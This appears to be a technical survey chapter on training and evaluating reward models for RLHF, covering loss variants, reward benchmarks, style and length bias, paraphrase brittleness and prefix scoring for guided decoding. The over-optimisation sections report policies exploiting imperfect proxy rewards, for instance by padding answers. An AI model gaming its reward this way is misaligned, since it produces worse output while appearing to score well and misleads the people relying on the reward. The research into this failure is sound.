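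In *CodeScaler*, Zhu and colleagues trained a larger reward model on solutions that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote while it was learning to program by reinforcement learning. They paired solutions that passed every test (chosen) with solutions that failed at least one (rejected), which gave 52,574 pairs. They augmented about 30% of the samples by using a solution to a different problem as the rejected response, so that the reward model would learn to check that code was relevant to the question. They started from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, so the head was already trained, and ran three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

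*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch, to avoid overfitting. The loss itself makes overfitting likely. Suppose 75% of raters would prefer response A to response B. With many labels for this pair, the loss would be lowest when A's reward exceeded B's by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows without limit. On the first pass, the network hasn't seen the pairs before, so it has to rely on patterns they share. On later passes, it can reduce the loss by memorising individual pairs, including the wrongly labelled ones.

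*CodeScaler*'s labels come from running tests and should contain fewer mistakes than crowdsourced ones, so training for three epochs is probably less risky than it would be with chat preferences.

Developers choose among saved versions of the model by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared 40 chat models as starting points, saving each reward model every 20 steps and keeping the version with the best validation accuracy. Held-out loss is a less convenient guide because a few confident mistakes can dominate it. A pair with a score difference of −5 has a loss of about 5.0, more than thirteen times that of the pair in the worked example. However, if 20% of the held-out labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model has an accuracy of only 80%. Accuracy also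 depends only on the order of the two scores, so it doesn't measure whether the gaps between them are the right size.

### Using the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response was, and the loss can include this in several ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. The table applies them to the pair from the worked example, with $d = 0.8$.

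| Variant | Loss for one pair | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Margin, $m = 1$ | $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| Scaled, $m = 3$ | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | 1.113 | 0.93 |
| Soft label, $p = 0.65$ | $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.651 | −0.04 |

With a margin in the loss, the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected response's by more before the loss becomes small. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

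Scaling multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a factor of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset. The loss still doesn't set a target for the gap between the two rewards.

A soft label assigns a probability $p$ to the rater being right, instead of treating it as certain. The loss is then lowest at $d = \log(p/(1-p))$, which is 0.62 for $p = 0.65$ and 2.94 for $p = 0.95$. The gap of 0.8 in the table is larger than 0.62, so for $p = 0.65$ the gradient weight is slightly negative and training moves the two scores closer together. Label smoothing uses the same formula with one value of $p$ for every pair. It needs no grades from the annotators, and it stops the loss from falling indefinitely as the score difference grows.

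### Modelling ties

The standard model has no place for a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues replace it with an ordered logit model, an established statistical method for graded answers. In the simplest case there is one threshold $\zeta$, and

$$P(\text{first better}) = \sigma(d - \zeta), \qquad P(\text{second better}) = \sigma(-d - \zeta),$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. For $d = 0.8$ and $\zeta = 0.6$, the first response wins 55% of the time, the second wins 20% of the time, and 25% are ties. A tied pair then pulls the two scores together. For a pair with a winner, the loss is a margin loss with margin $\zeta$, but the model learns the margin from the data. If the data contained no ties, the threshold would shrink to zero and the model would become Bradley-Terry again.

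Afsharrad and colleagues used seven levels of preference with symmetric thresholds. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for eight epochs with a batch size of 64, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for evaluating reward models. Each method's average over the six settings was 78.5% for the ordered model, 76.8% for scaling, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. The ordered model came first in only three of the six settings, so its advantage isn't very consistent. The results don't include the standard loss.

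They did compare the ordered model with the standard loss in one setting, where it made 282 errors on RewardBench to the standard model's 433. They also report that the average score gap in wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller (0.50 versus 3.83), and take this as a sign that the remaining errors are less severe. The gaps are hard to compare because the two models' scores may be on different scales. The ordered model is trained with a penalty that keeps its thresholds small, which probably shrinks all its score differences, including those in correctly ranked pairs.

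### Rankings, centring and distance

When raters rank $K$ responses, the loss can use the whole ranking at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all $K$, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice has a probability proportional to $e^r$. For scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.4} + e^{-0.3}} \times \frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4} + e^{-0.3}} \approx 0.60 \times 0.67 = 0.40,$$

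and the loss is $-\log 0.40$, or about 0.92. With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With nine, it counts the ranking as one observation instead of 36. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a reward model of this type.

Reward centring deals with the arbitrary level of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as subtracting a running mean, which preserves the differences between scores and removes one overall offset, but not offsets that vary between prompts. Another method adds a small penalty to the loss, such as $0.01\,(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4 the penalty is 0.026, and after adding 5 to both it is 1.35, so training favours the lower pair. The penalty pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero, even when both responses are excellent or both are poor.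 Haque and colleagues instead adjust the scores during reinforcement learning, by whitening them (rescaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one) and clipping them at ±3.

The standard loss also gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are far apart. The gradient for the reward head is $-(1-\sigma(d))(h_w - h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, so its size depends on the distance between them as well as on how wrong the model is. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that the gradient for the whole network still grew with this distance. A refusal paired with a harmful answer therefore produces a large update, while two programs that differ by a single bug produce a small one because their hidden states are similar, even if the model ranks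 them wrongly.

Xie and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where many pairs are close, they report gains of over 5%. The correction may be less helpful with crowdsourced labels, since it gives extra weight to pairs of similar responses, which are often the ones raters get wrong.

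### Is the Bradley-Terry model necessary?

Sun and colleagues argue that to pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need accurate preference probabilities, and an ordinary classifier can learn the ranking. They split up each pair, label the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, and train the classifier on single responses. The reward is the log-odds the classifier gives to "good". In effect, the classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a typical rival.

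They tested this in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models generating responses to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Existing reward models labelled the responses in place of human raters, with simulated errors in 5 to 38% of the labels. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, most clearly when labels were noisy, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry models did worse on noisy data even though the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Human labels probably contain more than 10% errors, which would favour the classifiers.

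However, the experiment trained only small networks and decision trees on fixed representations of the text, while the usual procedure also trains the underlying language model. It tested only best-of-n, because running PPO for every set-up would have taken too much compute. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as their order. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. Best-of-n picks the same response either way, but reinforcement learning will move the policy much too far towards the third one, because the inflated gap outweighs the penalty.

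In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also determine how rewards for different prompts relate to each other, which same-prompt pairs leave open. Although a reward model can score any two responses, it is less clear that people could make these comparisons, because a rater may have no sensible way to decide whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix.

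A classifier can also be combined with a Bradley-Terry model. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on ratings of single responses also lowers an upper limit on how often the model misorders pairs. This supports training on ratings as well as comparisons when ratings are available.

Xing's analysis implies that replacing the Bradley-Terry loss can't solve the problem of hidden differences. For any set of rewards, some combination of attention levels and default biases would make raters produce exactly the observed votes. A larger network or more votes of the same kind therefore can't recover the true rewards without further assumptions. When raters' attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed even to tell which of two responses is better.

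## Where fitted rewards fail on whole responses

A reward model's pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from its own dataset isn't very informative. Raters disagree so often that accuracy on the older datasets tops out at 60 to 70%. The held-out pairs also share the quirks of the training pairs, such as any preference raters had for long answers. Researchers have therefore built separate tests from pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason.

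### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), was the first of these tests to become widely used. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four main categories. Chat contains ordinary requests with a clear difference in quality, and Chat Hard contains trick questions and near misses. Safety covers dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Reasoning contains correct code and mathematics paired with faulty versions, and the two programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens. The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, so random guessing scores 50%.

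In one part of Chat Hard, the rejected response is a polished answer to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B, one of the larger reward models of the time, ranked only 31.3% of these pairs correctly, compared with 91.9% of ordinary chat pairs with fairly close ratings. Random guessing would have done better, so the model must have been responding to something the wrong answers had more of, probably polish.

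Other failures are easier to trace to the training data. UltraRM-13b, trained mainly for helpfulness, preferred a refusal over a dangerous answer on only 18% of prompts that should be refused. On harmless prompts containing alarming words, it preferred the helpful answer 94.8% of the time. The top-ranked models did well on both kinds of prompt, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to safety examples in the models' training data.

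By early 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real chatbot conversations that no earlier test had used. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

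Having only two options also makes it easier to be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind many correct verdicts on pairs, but hardly ever found invalid reasoning behind a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that beats each of three wrong responses 80% of the time, independently, beats all three only 51% of the time. The table shows the categories and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original comparison. Its average score is 84.1%.

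| Category | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Detect subtle factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer refusing or complying, as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject off-topic answers | 98.4 |
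| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

The Ties category tests how a reward model scores equally correct answers, which standard training data leaves out because developers usually drop tied pairs. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 1.0 and brown 0.8 ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but it separates red from green far more than green from brown. Reinforcement learning with this model would mostly train the policy to say "red". The category's score therefore also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

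The same Skywork model, with only 8 billion parameters, was still the best scalar reward model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). Its weakest category is precise instructions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that the Skywork model scored 64.1% there, against 81.9% for a judge model that works through written criteria, although the judge did far worse on safety (72.4% against 96.7%). An instruction to avoid a letter, for example, requires checking every word, which is probably easier for a model that can go through criteria one by one than for one that has to score the response from a single hidden state.

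### Length and style

Suppose raters chose the longer response in 60% of the training pairs. A reward model that uses only which response is longer can lower its average Bradley-Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by scoring the longer one about 0.4 higher. This gain is small, but length is very easy to detect, and the loss counts a gain from length the same as a gain from accuracy. Favoring length may even be correct on the training data, since longer answers are often more informative. The reward fails when a policy learns to raise its score by writing longer answers that contain no extra information.

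Policies do learn this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw policies trained in the InstructGPT set-up give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

RM-Bench tests for style bias. Each prompt has a better and a worse response that differ subtly in content, and both come in several styles, from concise text to long answers with headings and lists. In easy comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the worse response has the more elaborate style. The percentages below come from a collection of results in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

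| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

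The first model's accuracy falls by 47 percentage points from the easy comparisons to the hard ones, where it is below chance, while the last model's accuracy falls by only four points.

The three Llama-3.1-8B models offer the best evidence about the cause. They have the same size and the same kind of reward head, and Skywork trained them all on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Accuracy on hard comparisons still rose from 49.3% to 93.5% as the training set grew and its curation improved, so the loss doesn't make a strong style bias inevitable. Model size also matters. Between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models, accuracy barely changed on easy comparisons but rose by 15 points on hard ones, presumably because a model that can detect the error in a response relies less on style. The gain from the larger dataset may be somewhat overstated, since RM-Bench was already public when Skywork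 assembled that dataset.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller policies relied more on length, but adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Rewording the same response

A reward model should rank two responses the same way when their wording changes but their meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench and tested ten of its top models, seven with a reward head and three generative. Some transformations are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks around the prompt and response. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos or a paraphrase written by another language model. A third group targets particular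 subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

Accuracy fell for both kinds of reward model at every size, often to below 50%. The most accurate of the seven models lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

One transformation exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In all its mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, so some of the apparent skill at mathematics was evidently a preference for the boxed format.

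Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models to predict the ratings in HelpSteer2, using squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. The standard version was still brittle, falling from 93.6% to 78.3% on Chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on Reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered the score by about 5 points in each of these categories and 12 on Safety, so most of the drop on Chat and Reasoning came from stranger edits. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, in which case a different ranking isn't necessarily a mistake.

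They then used the same paraphrased responses to train two more models. For one, they added the paraphrases to the training examples with the original ratings. For the other, they added a penalty to the loss when the model scored a response and its paraphrase differently.

| Training | Chat, original | Chat, transformed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 |
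| Penalty for inconsistent scores | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |

Since the paraphrases were the same for both models, the difference between their drops in accuracy must come from the loss. But the penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs by about three points, and on Safety the standard model remained the most accurate even after the transformations.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to test reward models built from Gemma and Qwen, including some trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and attributes the brittleness to superficial cues in the training data. Together with Wu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the misleading cues come from the data and that neither standard loss discourages a model from using them. Rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities are also sensitive to paraphrase, because paraphrasing directly changes those probabilities.

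### Over-optimisation

The tests so far use fixed responses, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, so they tend to produce ones the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, pushing the learned reward higher makes the responses worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Measuring this with human raters would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a policy, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and scored the responses with the gold model.

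The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d),$$

where the first formula is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-n the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as an illustration. The gold reward then peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and it is back to zero at $d = 5$.

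Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also raised the gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't change the gold reward, but four times as much data improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, yet its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

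Policies trained with a KL penalty achieved no higher gold reward than those trained without it at the same KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Wrong labels can't explain the fall in this experiment, because every label agreed with the gold model. Random error in the proxy isn't enough either. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each unit of extra proxy reward brings, on average,

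$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

units of extra gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never declines. For it to decline, the proxy's errors must get worse as optimisation proceeds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this happens mainly because the policy moves away from the responses that the proxy trained on. Among those responses longer may always have meant better, for example, and the proxy carries on rewarding length where this has stopped being true. The experiment used only one type of loss, so it leaves open how much another loss would have delayed the peak.

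*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of how the true reward can change during optimisation against an imperfect reward model. It may rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on whether the reward model's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

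Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and keeps the KL divergence below $K$, the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy is at most

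$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about $\log N$. This gives the limit in terms of $K$. The limit in terms of $M$ follows because $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ responses, of which a share $p$ suits the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so they can do no better than choose the best of the suitable ones.

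In this theoretical model, the bound holds however the developer fits the reward to the comparisons, so changing the loss cannot overcome it. But the model assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses outside the pair, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises to other responses. Only experiments can therefore show whether the rule describes real reward models.

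Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found, for each proxy, the $n$ at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this $n$, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. A curve using $\log M$ instead explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that the benefit of more data grows extremely slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

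The pattern also held when random labelling errors flipped 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. In practice, the KL divergence should grow only in proportion to $\log M$, since a larger KL budget mostly gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences or with actual reinforcement learning.

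### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Suppose a reward model scores a policy's three usual responses to a prompt 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the order is right, the model's pairwise accuracy on them is 100%, and best-of-n will pick the best response. But reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to how far each reward is from the average, and here the differences are tiny.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

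$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning provably needs time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of $-1/3$ to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound holds for raising either the gold reward or the learned one, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. For a simplified type of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a high score to some response that is actually good.

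In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxies with the Bradley-Terry loss, changing only how many of the training prompts came with on-policy responses, which the policy itself wrote. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses, which came from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so they first put all the rewards on a common scale.

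| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They used each reward to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The deliberately squeezed reward partly explains the negative correlations, and the comparison included only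 a handful of rewards. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the gold reward levels off earlier when a policy is trained on a proxy and may start to fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward didn't rise to match.

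The five proxies used the same loss, yet the variance was twice as high for the proxy trained only on on-policy pairs as for the one trained on none. The low variance here therefore came mostly from training on other models' responses. The loss pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses apart only in the pairs it trains on, and the policy's own responses may be much more alike than the responses in those pairs.

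A benchmark can't measure reward variance, because the variance depends on which policy the reward model will train. This fits with how poorly benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of that year, a higher RewardBench score went with worse performance after RLHF.

RewardBench 2 is a better guide to best-of-n performance. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Very low-scoring reward models gave poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones when the reward model and the policy started from the same base model. When the base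 models differed, the results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

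## What the loss leaves undecided about individual tokens

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only two numbers from each preference pair, the scores at the ends of the two responses. Critics draw several distinct conclusions from this. Some point out that the loss doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. Others object that a single score doesn't assign credit to individual tokens, so reinforcement learning needs many samples to estimate each token's contribution. Still others worry that the hidden states get too little supervision. For this reason, one family of reward models, discussed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), keeps the language-model head and regularises the hidden states so that they can still generate text.

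These problems can occur separately. Unconstrained prefix scores cause harm only if a program uses them, but credit assignment is difficult even when no one scores prefixes.

### Why a prefix can get any score

A reward head can turn the hidden state at any token into a number, so a reward model can score an incomplete response. But the loss uses only the score at the end of a complete response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained this way may give a prefix any value.

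Their proof treats the score of a prefix as a running total of token rewards. With $y_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens and $r_j$ for the reward of token $j$ given everything before it,

$$r(x, y_{1:t}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} r_j.$$

The preference data constrain only the total reward for the complete response. A response of four tokens has four unknown token rewards and one total, so three of the rewards can take any values as long as the fourth brings the sum to that total.

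Suppose the rejected response scores 0 and the chosen one, which has four tokens, scores 2. The three reward models below have the same loss on this pair.

| Reward model | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | Complete response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.127 |
| C | 40 | −7 | 3 | 2 | 0.127 |

More preference pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them, because every pair consists of complete responses.

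The theorem only shows what the loss permits, and it assumes that every score can vary independently. In a real reward model, the same weights compute all the scores, and a long prefix resembles a short response. Training is therefore unlikely to produce Model C. Finding out how arbitrary the prefix scores of real reward models are requires measurement.

### The prefix scores of real reward models

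*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's summarisation project in detail, lists a 1-billion-parameter reward model's scores at each token of a summary. The score is −4.87 after the first token and stays below −3.9 at nearly every position shown. It then rises to −1.83 and 0.24 over the last two tokens of text and reaches 0.65 at the token that marks the end. Scores before the end token were almost always negative for every reward model and policy in the study.

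A constant offset like this would be harmless if better prefixes still got higher scores. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. Excluding ties, an ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the complete ones. With at most ten pairs per length, this is only weak evidence that the prefix scores were no better than guessing.

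Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. They generated 1,000 responses to a request for help with breaking into a bank account, and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were substantially correlated. Stopping every response whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's score at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still found the same winner. That cutoff can't be known in advance, so their actual method drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring responses whenever the GPU is about to run out of memory. On a single GPU, it reached rewards that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match.

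*InCo-DPO* (2025) similarly reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and its final score, for UltraFeedback prompts. This figure is probably too high. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. The correlation also seems to pool all the prompts. Scores can be higher overall for some prompts than for others, which would make the pooled correlation positive even if the reward model couldn't distinguish between two partial answers to the same prompt.

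*TreeBoN* (2024) disputes the assumption behind early stopping. It tracked scores sentence by sentence, and they fluctuated so much that a response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one.

Both findings can be true. A program can discard bad candidates with prefix scores that are only roughly right after a few hundred tokens, because by then a refusal and instructions for a burglar already look very different. Choosing the next token requires much more accurate scores, because the prefixes being compared differ in a single token.

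### Guided decoding

Guided decoding, also called reward-guided text generation, uses a reward model to choose each token while leaving the language model's weights alone. It appeals to people who can't afford to fine-tune a large model. At each step, the program takes the language model's most likely next tokens (ten in Rashid and colleagues' experiments), appends each one to the prefix, and runs the reward model on the result. Candidate $v$ then gets the score

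$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) + g\, r(x, y_{1:t-1}, v),$$

where $g$ sets the strength of the guidance. The program either picks the candidate with the highest score or converts the scores back into probabilities and samples.

Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and $g$ is 1. If both extended prefixes score 0, the probabilities stay the same. If the second scores 1 instead, its weight becomes $0.4 \times e^{1} = 1.09$. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, so the second token is now more likely.

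Reward model A gives every unfinished prefix a score of 0, so the guidance has no effect until the last token, when there is hardly anything left to decide. Guidance does harm when the scores of candidates differ for no meaningful reason. An error of 1 in a candidate's prefix score changes that candidate's odds by a factor of 2.7, and this can happen at every token. The negative scores in the summarisation example are not a problem in themselves, because an offset shared by all the candidates cancels.

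### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose to train the reward model on prefixes too. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length $t$ and let the prefixes inherit the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{w,1:t}) - r(x, y_{l,1:t})\big).$$

Using prefixes of every possible length would take a lot of compute, so only a sample is used. For the summarisation data, the sample contains about twice as many prefixes as there are complete pairs.

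An inherited label can obviously be wrong. A response may lose because of an error in its last sentence, and its first sentence then counts as rejected although there was nothing wrong with it. Their Lemma 2 describes what the reward model learns from such labels, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network:

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_{1,1:i}) - r(x, y_{2,1:j})\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_{1,1:i}, y_{2,1:j}\big).$$

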